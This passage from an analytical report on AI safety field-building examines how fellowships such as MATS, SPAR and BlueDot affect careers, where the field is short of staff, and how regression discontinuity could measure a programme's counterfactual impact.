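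MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that season instead, and let them choose several answers. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company unconnected with alignment, and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. MATS therefore seems to have improved work that many of them might have tried anyway.

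In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the programme had helped them, and 123 replied. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

The CV, contacts and references together were mentioned more than twice as often as skill. Skill makes a researcher more useful wherever she works, while a better CV mostly helps her beat other applicants. The field gains from the better CV only if the employer would otherwise have chosen someone worse or hired no one. It can still help employers who receive hundreds of applications and need some way to choose.

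Kidd also objects to the standard that Thomas-Walters applies. He says MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know much more than outsiders. But it has funded these programmes for years, and nobody else can check its reasoning.

### People who have arrived since 2023

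Bergal's impression, for which she gives no figures, is that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often come to the subject directly. This fits what the programmes report about their applicants. If she is right, the effective altruism conferences and student groups that scored highly in the survey are a route that fewer newcomers now take.

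The most direct evidence that news now brings people into the work comes from Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and runs a remote mentoring programme called SPAR. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The average application was weaker than before, but the number of strong ones rose.

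People who think the cause no longer needs its founding movement can fairly cite these applicants, since nobody had to recruit them. Field-builders can answer that the applicants still wanted a mentor and went to an organisation to find one. SPAR expects to accept well over 500 of them, so roughly nine in ten will not get a place. More publicity for the programme would mainly increase the number of people it turns away.

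Newcomers also seem to become useful sooner. Kairos used to expect its best participants to need one to three years, and now expects five to nine months. This helps to answer the worry that AI will overtake recruits before they contribute, but only for the strongest recruits, such as the top tenth of SPAR participants. Kairos attributes the change mostly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. If so, the news is also part of the reason they become useful sooner.

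Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each one. Kairos thinks it was the main influence on a large fraction of them, partly because many had dealt with no other organisation in the field. That makes its claim more plausible than most, but someone who had read the news and would have applied to MATS anyway could have the same record. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years.

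### Who is missed

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimated just over a thousand for 2025. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and the field has grown since 2025, but it may still be training more junior researchers in 2026 than it employed in total the year before.

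The field is short of most kinds of workers. Żurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring and found that the gaps differ from one type of work to another.

| Kind of work | What the field has | What it seems to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Many junior researchers | Senior researchers, research managers and security specialists |
| Policy | 15–20 fellowships | Experienced political operators, and people who know both the technology and government |
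| Operations | Often hundreds of applicants for a job | Senior managers who also understand AI safety |
| Field-building | Student organisers, most of whom want to become researchers | People with strategic judgement and wide contacts |
| Grantmaking | 30–60 people worldwide | Enough staff to assess promising projects |

Żurek had worked in the field for only four months and warned that a few organisations, chiefly MATS and Coefficient Giving, wrote much of what she read. She found anecdotes but no solid data on whether the field has too few leaders and founders. She knew of very little recent public information on what policy organisations need.

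The shortage of senior people makes it harder for junior people to enter the field. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described organisations with money to hire but nobody free to supervise. These organisations look for people who can work alone from the first day. They most trust a recommendation from a known researcher who has worked with the candidate. An outsider may never get one, while a MATS fellow can get one in three months.

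The interviewees expected AI to make this worse. Senior engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while junior ones often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical staff and more for people with good judgement about what is worth doing.

#### Experienced people who try to join

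Experienced professionals can find it hard to move into AI safety, even when organisations have vacancies. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 people trying to enter the field, most with long careers in areas such as law, government and technology, and with seven people who run organisations or help them to hire. Thirteen of the professionals called it the most complicated career change they had attempted. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

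One difficulty is that employers ask candidates about the community instead of the job. Five of the people on the hiring side described questions that tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, taken part in known programmes or learned the vocabulary. Such questions can favour a student who has spent a summer in Berkeley over a lawyer with 20 years' experience. Someone with two decades in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

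Seven of the 18 could no longer justify continuing. Coefficient Giving's survey could not include them, and some had experience that organisations in the field say they want. The sample is small, though, and most people in it came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have been unusually frustrated.

Employers have reasons to be cautious. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Another received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters also complain that applicants use AI to write CVs that match the advertisement perfectly and then cannot discuss the experience they list.

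Żurek argues that effective altruism's organisers are almost the only group outside the AI safety community where an employer could look for experienced field-builders. One reader was astounded by this and suspected that employers were looking in the wrong places. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded more than a century ago, has chapters across the country, and trade unions, churches and voter registration campaigns have employed organisers for decades. Żurek agrees that such people exist but says they are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles rarely mention field-building. Organisers from other movements would have to learn about AI, but that may take less time than teaching a machine learning graduate to run an organisation.

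Communications staff face a similar problem because, according to interviewees, the field hardly recognises strategic communications as a profession. Exceptions include the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and helps pay for their work in newsrooms, and Floyd, whose acting experience helped him get his job making videos.

Some organisations have started to recruit people who already have careers. Kairos plans workshops for people in mid-career, and BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to join the field. Grants of that size could help a manager with a mortgage far more than additional reading material would. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that money can pay for a career change but something else has to prompt it, and suggests that organisers seek out experienced people instead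 of waiting for them to apply.

### Would someone else have done the job?

A fellowship can change a person's career and still add very little to the field. Thomas-Walters asks separately whether the person would have got the job without the programme and whether the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. Alumni surveys can address only the first question.

An invented example shows how much a programme's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows get jobs in AI safety, and 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme can advertise an 80% success rate, but it has changed only 20 careers. If those 20 jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, the field has gained 20 jobs' worth of work, but if employers would have filled them with people 90% as good, it has gained the equivalent of only two.

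Which figure is more accurate depends on the job. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one hiring manager says that each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready to advance, so losing one of them would matter little. There may be no adequate replacement for a head of operations, and an organisation without one may be unable to hire several researchers. A programme that trains ten senior managers could therefore add more than one that trains a hundred junior researchers, even if it places a smaller share of its trainees in jobs.

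Fellowships can also create jobs. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, then MATS should get credit for the jobs at Apollo, though Apollo's staff might have done similar work elsewhere.

Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that comes close to answering the question about employers. It reports 15 cases in which its headhunters led an organisation to hire somebody it was not otherwise considering. Even in those cases, the employer might have found another good candidate. Programmes could ask hiring managers, soon after each appointment, who came second and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied.

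### Comparing people on either side of the line

Programmes could answer the question about the person much better by comparing applicants just above the admission line with those just below it, the same test that would suit biosecurity fellowships. If those above the line are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the likeliest reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and its simplest version is a subtraction:

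Effect near the line = share of those just above it who enter the field − share of those just below it who do

This method doesn't require a survey, since most people list their employer online, and it can use applications from past years. Thomas-Walters says programmes should first get applicants' consent or establish another legal basis for using their data this way.

The method works best if selectors cannot reliably distinguish the lowest-ranked applicant they admit from the highest-ranked one they reject, and MATS has unusually good evidence that they can't. MATS (2026) compared information from applications with mentors' later ratings of the people admitted, and found that the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. A coding test helped predict who got in but was unrelated to mentors' ratings. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, so the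 test may still have screened out the weakest, but it probably revealed little about those near the admission cutoff.

For its summer 2026 programme, MATS had about 2,200 applicants. It used a scoring formula to select around 600, whom mentors then ranked. About 120 people received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. People who narrowly got an offer and those on the waiting list would make a much better comparison than applicants just above and below the cut-off at 600. That cut-off has the advantage of being set by a formula, but hardly anyone just above it got a place, so both groups would consist almost entirely of people who missed out.

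One cohort would be too small to estimate the effect precisely. Suppose 80% of the last 60 people admitted enter the field, compared with 60% of the 63 on the waiting list. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 16 points, so the true effect could be from 4 to 36 points. If the difference were only 10 points, the study could not rule out that MATS had no effect. Combining five cohorts of the same size would cut the margin to about 7 points, and several programmes could reach that sample size sooner by pooling their data.

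Some rejected applicants apply again or join a different fellowship, which complicates comparing them with those accepted. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants said they had applied before. If both groups end up in the field, this may mean that MATS makes little difference when a dozen similar programmes exist, but the programmes as a whole could still matter a great deal. Rejection may also discourage people, in which case part of the gap between the groups would come from harm to those turned away.

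A comparison near the line is also little help in judging a programme's effect on the strongest fellows, who may do most of the good, because they are far above the line and nobody like them was turned away. Their achievements are not a safe measure of what the programme adds either, since they are the people most likely to have succeeded without help.

A lottery would be even more convincing. One reader suggested that MATS choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd answered that AGI may be only a few years away, that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that slightly worse choices could do serious harm. These are reasonable objections to drawing lots for every place, but they are much weaker against drawing lots for only the last 20 if the selectors can barely tell those candidates apart. They don't apply to looking up what happened to people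 in earlier rounds.

BlueDot could begin by comparing its participants with the 108 people it turned away in 2022. Those people were probably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would make the course look more effective than it was. But if a third of them now work on AI safety too, the course can have recruited very few of the 123.
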